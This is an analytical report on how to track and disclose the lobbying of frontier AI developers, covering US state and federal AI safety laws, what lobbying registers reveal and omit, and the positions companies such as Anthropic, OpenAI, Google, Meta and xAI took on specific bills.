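# Tracking and Disclosing the Lobbying of Frontier AI Developers

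## What lobbying alignment means and which laws it is measured on

Lobbying alignment is the degree to which a company's lobbying agrees with a stated benchmark. One obvious benchmark is the company's own promises. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. They also lobby legislators, often on bills that would make such promises legal duties.

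People ask about lobbying alignment because a company can take back a voluntary promise, and its lobbying gives some indication of whether it wants its promises to be binding. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a report card on nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a danger threshold was near. It also found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' positions on legislation. The institute told OpenAI to "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments" and gave Google DeepMind nearly the same advice. It did not give xAI this advice; its recommendations for xAI begin with a more basic step, building a substantial safety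 team.

A mismatch between a company's promises and its lobbying doesn't prove bad faith, because the company may mean its promises and still think a particular bill is badly drafted. To judge the company fairly, readers need to know its objections as well as whether it supported or opposed the bill.

### Terms

Direct lobbying is when a company's own staff or hired lobbyists try to influence laws and regulations. Indirect lobbying is when trade associations, coalitions or groups the company funds do this for it. A company can stay silent on a bill while an association it pays dues to writes to the governor opposing the bill. A record of direct lobbying alone would then make the company look more neutral than it is.

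A tracker is a public, regularly updated record of companies' positions and lobbying, with evidence for each entry. If its compilers find no statement from a company on a bill, they should enter "no public position", which is different from a company declaring itself neutral. The number of such entries depends on what companies choose to reveal. A disclosure standard lists what a company should publish about its lobbying, in what form and how often.

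Such a record can be used to produce two scores. The disclosure score measures how much a company reveals about its lobbying, whatever it lobbies for. The alignment score measures how far the company's known lobbying agrees with a benchmark. A company that published every letter it sent, each opposing a safety bill, would score high on disclosure but low on alignment with most safety benchmarks. A company that published nothing would score low on disclosure, and its alignment score would depend on whatever leaked.

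Statutes define frontier developers by numerical thresholds. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates. A tracker need not adopt these thresholds, but it should record whether each company meets them. A developer below the revenue threshold that lobbies for strict duties on large developers is asking for rules that would apply to its bigger rivals but not to itself.

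### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

A company's lobbying can be compared with two kinds of benchmark to judge whether it is aligned with safety. An own-commitment benchmark is what the company has said it supports or will do. An external benchmark is a standard that someone outside the company has set for all companies. A company that has promised very little can fight every safety bill without contradicting itself, but it will still do badly against almost any external benchmark.

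For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. In July 2026 it was still urging Meta to set up auditing mechanisms for its framework. If both companies lobbied against a bill because it required audits, Anthropic would be opposing a legal requirement for something it had publicly promised. Meta would not be contradicting a promise of that kind, but its lobbying would count against it under any external benchmark that included audits.

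External benchmarks already exist in rough form. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups set out their minimum terms for a federal AI law: binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which also grades companies on policy, signed the letter. Readers of its grades therefore need to know whether a low mark means that a company broke its word or that it disagrees with the institute.

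Critics often combine the two questions. After *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft made the company's claim to put safety first unconvincing and that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. The first criticism compares the draft with Anthropic's own statements, while the second compares it with an outside standard and would apply even if Anthropic had made no promises.

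### The laws on which positions can be compared

**The EU AI Act** came into force in August 2024 and regulates AI across the European Union according to risk. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

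**California's SB 1047** would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor each year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but it still belongs in a tracker because it forced companies to take a position on liability as well as on paperwork.

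**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the lighter law that followed a year later. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must issue a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The law has applied since January 2026.

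**New York's RAISE Act**, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, became law in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed the bill with an audit requirement, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

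**Illinois SB 315**, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is adopted.

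Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws now on the books as one regulatory template. They share the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The differences lie mostly in deadlines and checks, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) makes clear:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
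|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (disclosure statement); January 2028 (framework and audit) |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
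| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Latham & Watkins list the contents of the "disclosure statement" in the Illinois column as the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons. The statement does not cover lobbying.

All three laws also define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from its developer's control. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same two figures. The shared wording makes companies'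 positions easier to compare. If a company accepts the definition in Sacramento but calls it unworkable in Washington, the tracker can show the two statements side by side.

**Federal preemption** is when a US federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, and it could override everything in the table. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has considered several versions of a preemption law but had enacted none as of early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

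Support for preemption is hard to score by itself, because one company may want a strong national rule while another expects a weak one or none. A tracker should therefore record what federal law each company would accept in exchange.

### The federal bills of late 2026

A tracker that started now would have to cover three more proposals that are not yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

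The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It exists in two versions. Obernolte introduced the original in July as H.R. 9925, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) counts Trahan among its five original cosponsors. That version preempted state law for only three specific functions, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, describes the clause as narrower than the June draft's. Trahan has since revised the Act, removing that clause, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Each record of a company's position therefore needs a date and a bill version. A company that endorsed the July bill may have done so because of the preemption clause, and a company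 could have opposed the RAISE Act with the audit but accepted it without the audit.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

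The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of these bills with formal backing from both parties. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), published with the outline on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take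 effect only after 18 months.

One clause of the SAFE AI draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Anthropic and OpenAI both support being able to slow or temporarily halt their work on frontier models, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in support of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these endorsements are heavily conditional, requiring several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. A limit imposed by the US government alone would not meet those conditions, so a company could lobby against the clause without breaking the literal terms of its own promise. It would still fail any external benchmark that requires support for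 government power over the pace of development.

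## What official lobbying registers reveal

Official registers are the obvious place to start looking for a company's lobbying, because companies must file by law and anyone can read the filings. The main US register, kept under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, covers attempts to influence Congress and the federal executive. It shows fairly well who lobbies, on what subjects and how much they spend, but not whether a company wanted a bill to pass or fail.

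Congress's stated purpose, preserved in the U.S. Code (2021), was to disclose the "identity and extent of the efforts of paid lobbyists", not to record their positions. A company can comply fully with the law without revealing what it asked for.

### Who has to register

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, gives the current registration thresholds. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter.

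The leading AI developers exceed these amounts many times over, so the definition of a lobbyist matters more to them. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning for the contacts count towards the 20%. A chief executive who meets several senators but spends less than 20% of their time on lobbying is not a lobbyist, and the company does not have to name them.

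A conversation with someone in the executive branch counts as a lobbying contact only if that person is a "covered" official, such as the president, a member of the White House staff, the head of an agency or a Schedule C political appointee. Most senior career civil servants are not covered, so a developer could discuss testing standards at length with an agency's career staff without making a lobbying contact. The Act also exempts communications that a federal contract requires, though not attempts to change policy or win a new contract. This exemption matters because several AI developers sell to the government. Anthropic, for example, signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

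### One quarterly report, field by field

Anthropic's report for January to March, filed on 20 April 2026, gives a single spending figure of $1,560,000 (Anthropic, 2026). This is an estimate that includes payments to outside lobbying firms. Anthropic used Method A, an accounting option that counts only what the Act defines as lobbying. Companies may use definitions from tax law instead, so two companies' totals don't always measure the same thing.

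The issue codes place the lobbying in broad subject areas, but there is no code for AI. Anthropic used the codes for the computer industry, science and technology, and defence, and mentioned AI in the free text under each.

Companies name bills in that free text. Anthropic gave the numbers of three: the KIDS Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. Most of the other entries are general headings, such as AI in health care or export controls. The heading closest to safety law is "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Federal preemption and a bill on safety testing would both fit under it, but neither appears in the report.

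Anthropic listed the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies it contacted. The last main field lists seven lobbyists, all employees. Three were new, and the report gives their earlier government jobs. One had been a special assistant to the president and Senate liaison until January 2025, and another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. These job histories help people study movement between government and AI companies.

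Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is longer, with seven issue codes and twelve numbered bills, and it adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. The bills include the Chip Security Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. For most of them, the only description is "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The report still does not mention preemption, although Obernolte and Trahan's draft dates from that quarter.

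OpenAI files much less detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists but no bills. One issue description reads, in full, "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". OpenAI listed the White House Office among the bodies it lobbied that quarter, when President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, but the filing doesn't show whether its lobbyists discussed the order.

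Both styles of reporting are common, and the law allows both because the U.S. Code requires bill numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable". Based on these reports, Anthropic would earn a higher disclosure score than OpenAI. Neither company's reports contain any information that could be used to calculate an alignment score.

### What the reports leave out

The most important omission is the company's position on a bill. Anthropic's entry for the KIDS Act in early 2026 refers to "provisions related to Kids Online Safety Package". A company could have filed that line whether it supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. The entry is evidence that Anthropic took an interest in the bill, but a tracker must look for the company's position in other documents, such as letters and testimony.

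The reports also don't name the officials whom lobbyists met or give the dates. An entry of "U.S. Senate" could mean one phone call to a junior aide or fifty meetings with committee chairs. Someone trying to work out whether a company influenced an amendment therefore can't use the federal register to check whether the company's lobbyists met the bill's sponsor in the week before the text changed.

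Companies also don't have to break down their spending by issue. Anthropic's $1.56 million covers everything from safety standards to funding for the Census Bureau. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes the company's dispute with the Pentagon that quarter over acceptable military uses of its models. Anthropic's lobbying report lists procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy among its subjects. The dispute may explain more of the rise in Anthropic's spending than any safety bill.

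State lobbying is missing as well. The quarterly spending totals that news organisations publish cover only federal work, as Fortune (2026) points out, while large technology companies also spend a great deal of time and money on state and local politics. This is a serious gap for the study of frontier AI, because the three US frontier safety laws enacted so far are all state laws. The federal register would not show which companies lobbied the California, New York or Illinois legislatures on them.

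Public relations mostly falls outside the Act too. Work counts as lobbying if its purpose is to support contacts with officials, so a briefing paper for a senator's staff counts, but a television advertisement aimed at voters generally doesn't. Election spending goes into separate reports and can be much larger than lobbying spending. Fortune quotes an estimate from April 2026 that major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Trade associations file their own reports, and a company that only pays dues to one does not count as an active participant in its lobbying.

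Finally, enforcement is slow. The congressional offices that receive the reports cannot enforce the law, so they refer cases to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 to 2024. About 63% were still awaiting further action in December 2024. These referrals are not evidence that the large AI developers break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic file publicly and on time, but their reports are weak because the law requires them to disclose so little.

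### Spending in 2026

Federal lobbying by AI developers grew quickly in the first half of 2026. The table combines Anthropic's first-quarter report with figures from Axios's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
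| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying and OpenAI spent $560,000. By June 2026, Anthropic had spent more in 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

The rows are hard to compare because Meta and Google lobby on every issue that affects their businesses. Meta's second-quarter subjects included online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure, and Google's figure isn't specific to Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so their totals are closer to a measure of AI lobbying, but they also include subjects such as copyright and military procurement that have little to do with frontier safety.

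*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any Big Tech firm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

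The $7.5 million may be too high. If it is 23% above the second quarter, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. But Stan gives OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $3.17 million for the second quarter and reports that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia. Nvidia therefore spent less than $1.97 million, and the three together spent less than about $5.1 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report by 24 Orë, also gives a lower third-quarter total for the same three companies, "nearly $6 million".

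Double counting is a plausible explanation. A company includes its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total, and the firms report the same payments as income, so adding the two sets of reports together counts that money twice. The same mistake would explain why the Washington Examiner gives Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 as $1.1 million, when Legilist, a site that republishes the filings, shows $840,000 in the company's own report. A tracker can avoid this by using only the company's own figure when the company has filed one.

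Even an accurate lobbying total doesn't show which policies the money supported. POGO's $7.5 million includes spending by both Nvidia, which has publicly fought restrictions on chip exports, and Anthropic, which has publicly argued for them. Totals for election spending, which is not lobbying in the legal sense, have the same defect. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. A combined figure of $145 million for "AI money in politics" would hide the fact that the two groups had opposite aims.

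Commentators still infer from the totals which side the money supports. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's donation is a clear counterexample, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser may be right that most of the money opposes regulation, but the lobbying reports don't contain enough information to confirm it.

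### Counting lobbyists and subjects

Other researchers count people instead of dollars. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of the 13,699 registered federal lobbyists. The number had grown by 168% since 2022. For this count, published in *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House's lobbying data for 2020 to 2025 and flagged every report that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms. About 90% of the lobbyists counted for 2025 were included because their reports mentioned AI itself.

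One person may lobby for many clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and business groups accounted for 82% of them. The rest involved unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the 31 largest clients in the report, each of which had at least 28 AI lobbyists.

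These figures are good evidence that interest in AI policy has spread, but much weaker evidence about frontier safety. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year, in a report mostly about hospital payments, counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* describes how defence contractors added AI to work they were already doing. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, for instance, mentioned it in connection with unmanned surface vessels. The keyword method also misses some lobbying, as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge. Their search would not find a report that refers only to "energy infrastructure", even if it concerned data centres.

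Tanglis and O'Grady go further and write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data don't support this, because they counted lobbyists without recording what any of them asked for, and Congress might have failed to pass a law for other reasons. The 82% corporate share is worrying in itself, since legislators probably heard far more from business than from anyone else, but some of those businesses wanted regulation, at least of their competitors.

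Hillier had similar trouble in *Feeling the Elephant* when trying to chart which groups lobbied on which AI issues. The reports are easy to download in bulk, and Hillier hoped to sort them by topic. One report from late 2024 shows that Microsoft paid West Front Strategies $60,000. The firm's three lobbyists listed AI in the same entry as cloud computing, supply-chain security, online platforms' legal immunity, privacy and government surveillance, so the report doesn't show how much of the quarter they spent on AI.

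Keywords failed in other ways too. "Safety" matched reports about both protecting children online and the risk that AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend. "Preemption" was worse, because state AI laws had not become a major issue before mid-2025 and nearly all the matching reports until then concerned banks and other financial institutions. Hillier still concluded that big technology companies dominate the flow of information to Congress, and that venture capital firms and industry groups also lobby heavily. Both conclusions are about the volume of lobbying, the only thing the reports measure reasonably well.

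This bundling most affects estimates of total spending on AI lobbying, because an analyst has to decide how much of each payment to attribute to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' AI-related earnings at a record $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 and almost $130 million for the year. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported another Bloomberg Government analysis, which found more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year before. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the end of that year. The two analyses must have counted different things, so their figures should not be combined into one trend.

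### Registers that ask for more

Several US states require disclosures that federal law does not. In Iowa, lobbyists must declare their client's position on every bill they lobby on, a rule that the Alliance for Justice (2025), an association of advocacy groups, calls unusual. The Iowa Legislature's *Lobbyist Declarations* publicly lists the bill, lobbyist, client, position and time of filing for each declaration. In March 2026, for example, a lobbyist for the Iowa Primary Care Association declared "Against" on HSB 766, while another lobbyist declared several clients "Undecided". Because an "Undecided" entry is a statement from the client, a tracker could distinguish it from the absence of a declaration. The dates would also show whether a company changed its position after an amendment. Iowa requires less detail about money, and organisations that employ lobbyists report only their total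 spending.

Other states use finer categories. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) gives examples from Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho. Montana's reports show whether lobbying aimed to support, oppose or modify a measure. In Colorado, clients report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. "Amending" gives some information, but it doesn't distinguish a company that wants to repair a badly drafted audit clause from one that wants to delete it.

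*CHORUS* (Hall 2023) uses these records to compile more than 13 million positions that interest groups and individuals stated on bills in 17 state legislatures over 25 years. A tracker of AI developers would need only a tiny fraction of that number, but the most important AI bills have come before legislatures whose registers don't record positions.

New York's lobbying portal shows which bills lobbyists are trying to influence but not which side they are on, according to Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). For example, it can show that a company lobbied on the RAISE Act, but not whether the company wanted the audit requirement removed. A state bill, S9557/A9559, would require lobbyists to report their positions. Had that rule applied in 2025, it could have helped to show which companies were behind the industry pressure that NYU Stern's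 researchers describe in the negotiations over the Act.

California's Political Reform Act has the same gap. It requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they paid and which bills and agency actions they tried to influence, but not what position they took. The state's register can therefore show which developers lobbied on SB 1047 and SB 53, which the federal register can't. Legislative committees' published analyses are a better source for positions because they often list a bill's declared supporters and opponents.

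The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Companies update their entries once a year, giving a spending range, the number of people involved, the associations they belong to and the EU laws and policies they try to influence. The entry has no field for whether a company supports or opposes those laws and policies. The yearly spending range is also less precise than the quarterly figures in the United States, so the register on its own is not much of an improvement on US disclosure.

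The Commission's list of meetings is the more useful addition. Commissioners, their close advisers and senior officials must publish the date, organisation and subject of their meetings with lobbyists, and since 2025 so must managers throughout the Commission. A researcher can therefore see that a particular official met a particular AI developer on a particular day, which the US federal register never shows, and can compare the date with changes to a draft. The subject may be only a few words, such as the name of a law. The 2025 rules also require minutes, which can show what the company asked for if the official writes them in enough detail. The list omits meetings with Commission staff below management level and the lobbying of national governments, whose ministers vote on EU laws in the Council.

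## What letters, testimony and leaked documents show about positions on bills

Most lobbying registers don't show which side a company took, so a tracker has to look for positions in the companies' own words. A signed letter to a legislator or governor is the best place to start, because it is dated and usually concerns one version of one bill. It proves that the company took that position on that day. Testimony is nearly as good, although a witness may talk about regulation in general without taking a position on a bill. But companies know that the public will read both, and they may ask for something else in private. Documents that journalists obtain without a company's help are much rarer, but they are the only direct way to check whether it did.

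### Direct positions by company and law

Most entries in the table come from the policy pages of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The exact dates come from the companies' own letters and posts, which sometimes support a different reading from the index's. "No public position" means the institute lists no statement by the company itself. The Google DeepMind column includes statements by its parent, Google. The table omits the positions of trade associations and those of Microsoft, which the institute does not grade.

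| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No public position | Sought lighter duties (2022–23) | Sought lighter duties (undated) | Sought lighter duties (2022–23) | No public position |
| SB 1047 | Support if amended, then qualified approval (21 August 2024) | Oppose (21 August 2024) | Oppose unless amended (2024) | Concerns (2024) | No public position; chief executive in favour (2024) |
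| SB 53 | Support (September 2025) | Praise for the enacted law (15 July 2026) | No public position | Praise after the legislature passed it (2025) | No public position |
| RAISE Act | No public position; policy head critical (2025) | Praise for the enacted law (15 July 2026) | No public position | No public position | No public position |
| SB 315 | Support (by June 2026) | Support (by June 2026) | No public position | No public position | No public position |
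| Federal preemption | Oppose (2025); own draft bill would override state frontier laws (October 2026) | Support (March 2025) | Prefers federal rules (2025) | Support (2025) | No public position |

Thirteen of the thirty cells show no public position. Six of those are xAI's, and five are Google DeepMind's or Meta's. In each of those five cases, the institute found that an industry group linked to the company opposed the bill, so the lack of a public position does not suggest the company was indifferent.

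The institute's summaries sometimes state a company's position more firmly than the documents behind them. The institute records both Google and Meta as opponents of SB 1047, but Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta registered only "Concerns". A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in August 2024 also describes their letters to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, as expressing concerns. Meta had a serious concern, that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, and "oppose" may fairly summarize what it wanted. A tracker should still print the company's own label next to the code its compilers choose.

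Praise for a bill is weaker evidence of a company's support once the bill has passed, because the company risks much less than it would by endorsing the bill while legislators are still deciding how to vote. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act in July 2026, when both were already law.

The companies' clearest public decisions on the EU AI Act also came late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the voluntary Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing shows how a company chose to comply with the Act but is poor evidence of whether the company had wanted it, since OpenAI and Google both signed after pressing for lighter duties on general-purpose models.

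The preemption row leaves out the most detail, because a company's code can stay the same while what it would accept in place of state law changes. OpenAI's entry is based on proposals it sent to the White House in March 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asking for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" and offering a "voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government. By July 2026 OpenAI was asking for a national law with mandatory independent audits and incident reporting. It favoured a single national standard both times, but the first proposal would have replaced state duties with voluntary ones.

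Anthropic's record on preemption was more consistent than it looks, at least until late 2026. It opposed federal efforts to override state laws in 2025. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it also wrote that the federal government was the best place to deal with frontier safety, which the institute treats as a departure from Anthropic's earlier view. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want a federal law and still object to removing state laws before one exists.

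### Positions that don't fit a one-word code

**Anthropic on SB 1047.** Anthropic's view of the bill changed as legislators amended it. In the summer of 2024 it sent them a "Support if Amended" letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the changes Anthropic wanted, which included dropping a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division and ending most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. On 15 August a state Assembly committee passed a version with some of these changes.

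Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Anthropic never asked him to sign the bill, though the Future of Life Institute calls the letter cautious support. Anthropic set out pros and cons to help Newsom decide, and he could have quoted the letter in support of either decision. The cons included a state agency's influence over audits, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and short deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic also gave general advice on regulation that it said would apply whether or not the bill became law.

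Amodei has since described a more active role. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a long post that he published on 7 December 2026. He recalled thinking that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He says he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor to repeat the company's position. Probably only he could have supplied these details, but they are one participant's memories, published two years later in answer to critics. By his account, the minimum he was aiming for was neutrality, not support.

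"Qualified approval" is probably the fairest code for this letter, recorded with the date and the bill version. Plain "support" would equate it with Anthropic's outright endorsement of SB 53 a year later. The tracker should also record the amendment requests separately. Anthropic helped to weaken the bill before becoming the only large developer to write favourably about it, and a single code for the final version would record only the approval.

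**OpenAI's letter on harmonisation.** On 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of a letter it had just sent to Governor Newsom. OpenAI asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI said in the same post that it had signed the Code and had committed to working with the federal centre, so it would probably have counted as compliant under its proposal from the day the law took effect.

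The post doesn't mention SB 53. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute filed the letter under preemption and entered "No public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53, and it kept both entries in July 2026. Neither entry is quite right. OpenAI wanted the state itself to accept other commitments in place of the state's rules, which is not preemption. Although OpenAI did not name the bill, its request would have removed most of SB 53's effect on the developers it was written to cover.

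Coding the letter as opposition to SB 53 would be reasonable, but it would still be an inference. It would be safer to enter "sought exemption through other agreements", quote the request, and label the link to SB 53 as the compilers' own inference. SB 315, a law that OpenAI later endorsed, contains a milder version of the idea, letting developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

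OpenAI's position on SB 53 became clearer after the bill became law. Gizmodo writes that the company "ultimately endorsed" it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 that proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into a federal framework. The Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence the next day, left OpenAI's entry for SB 53 blank. The blank reasonably describes the company's position before enactment but is now out of date.

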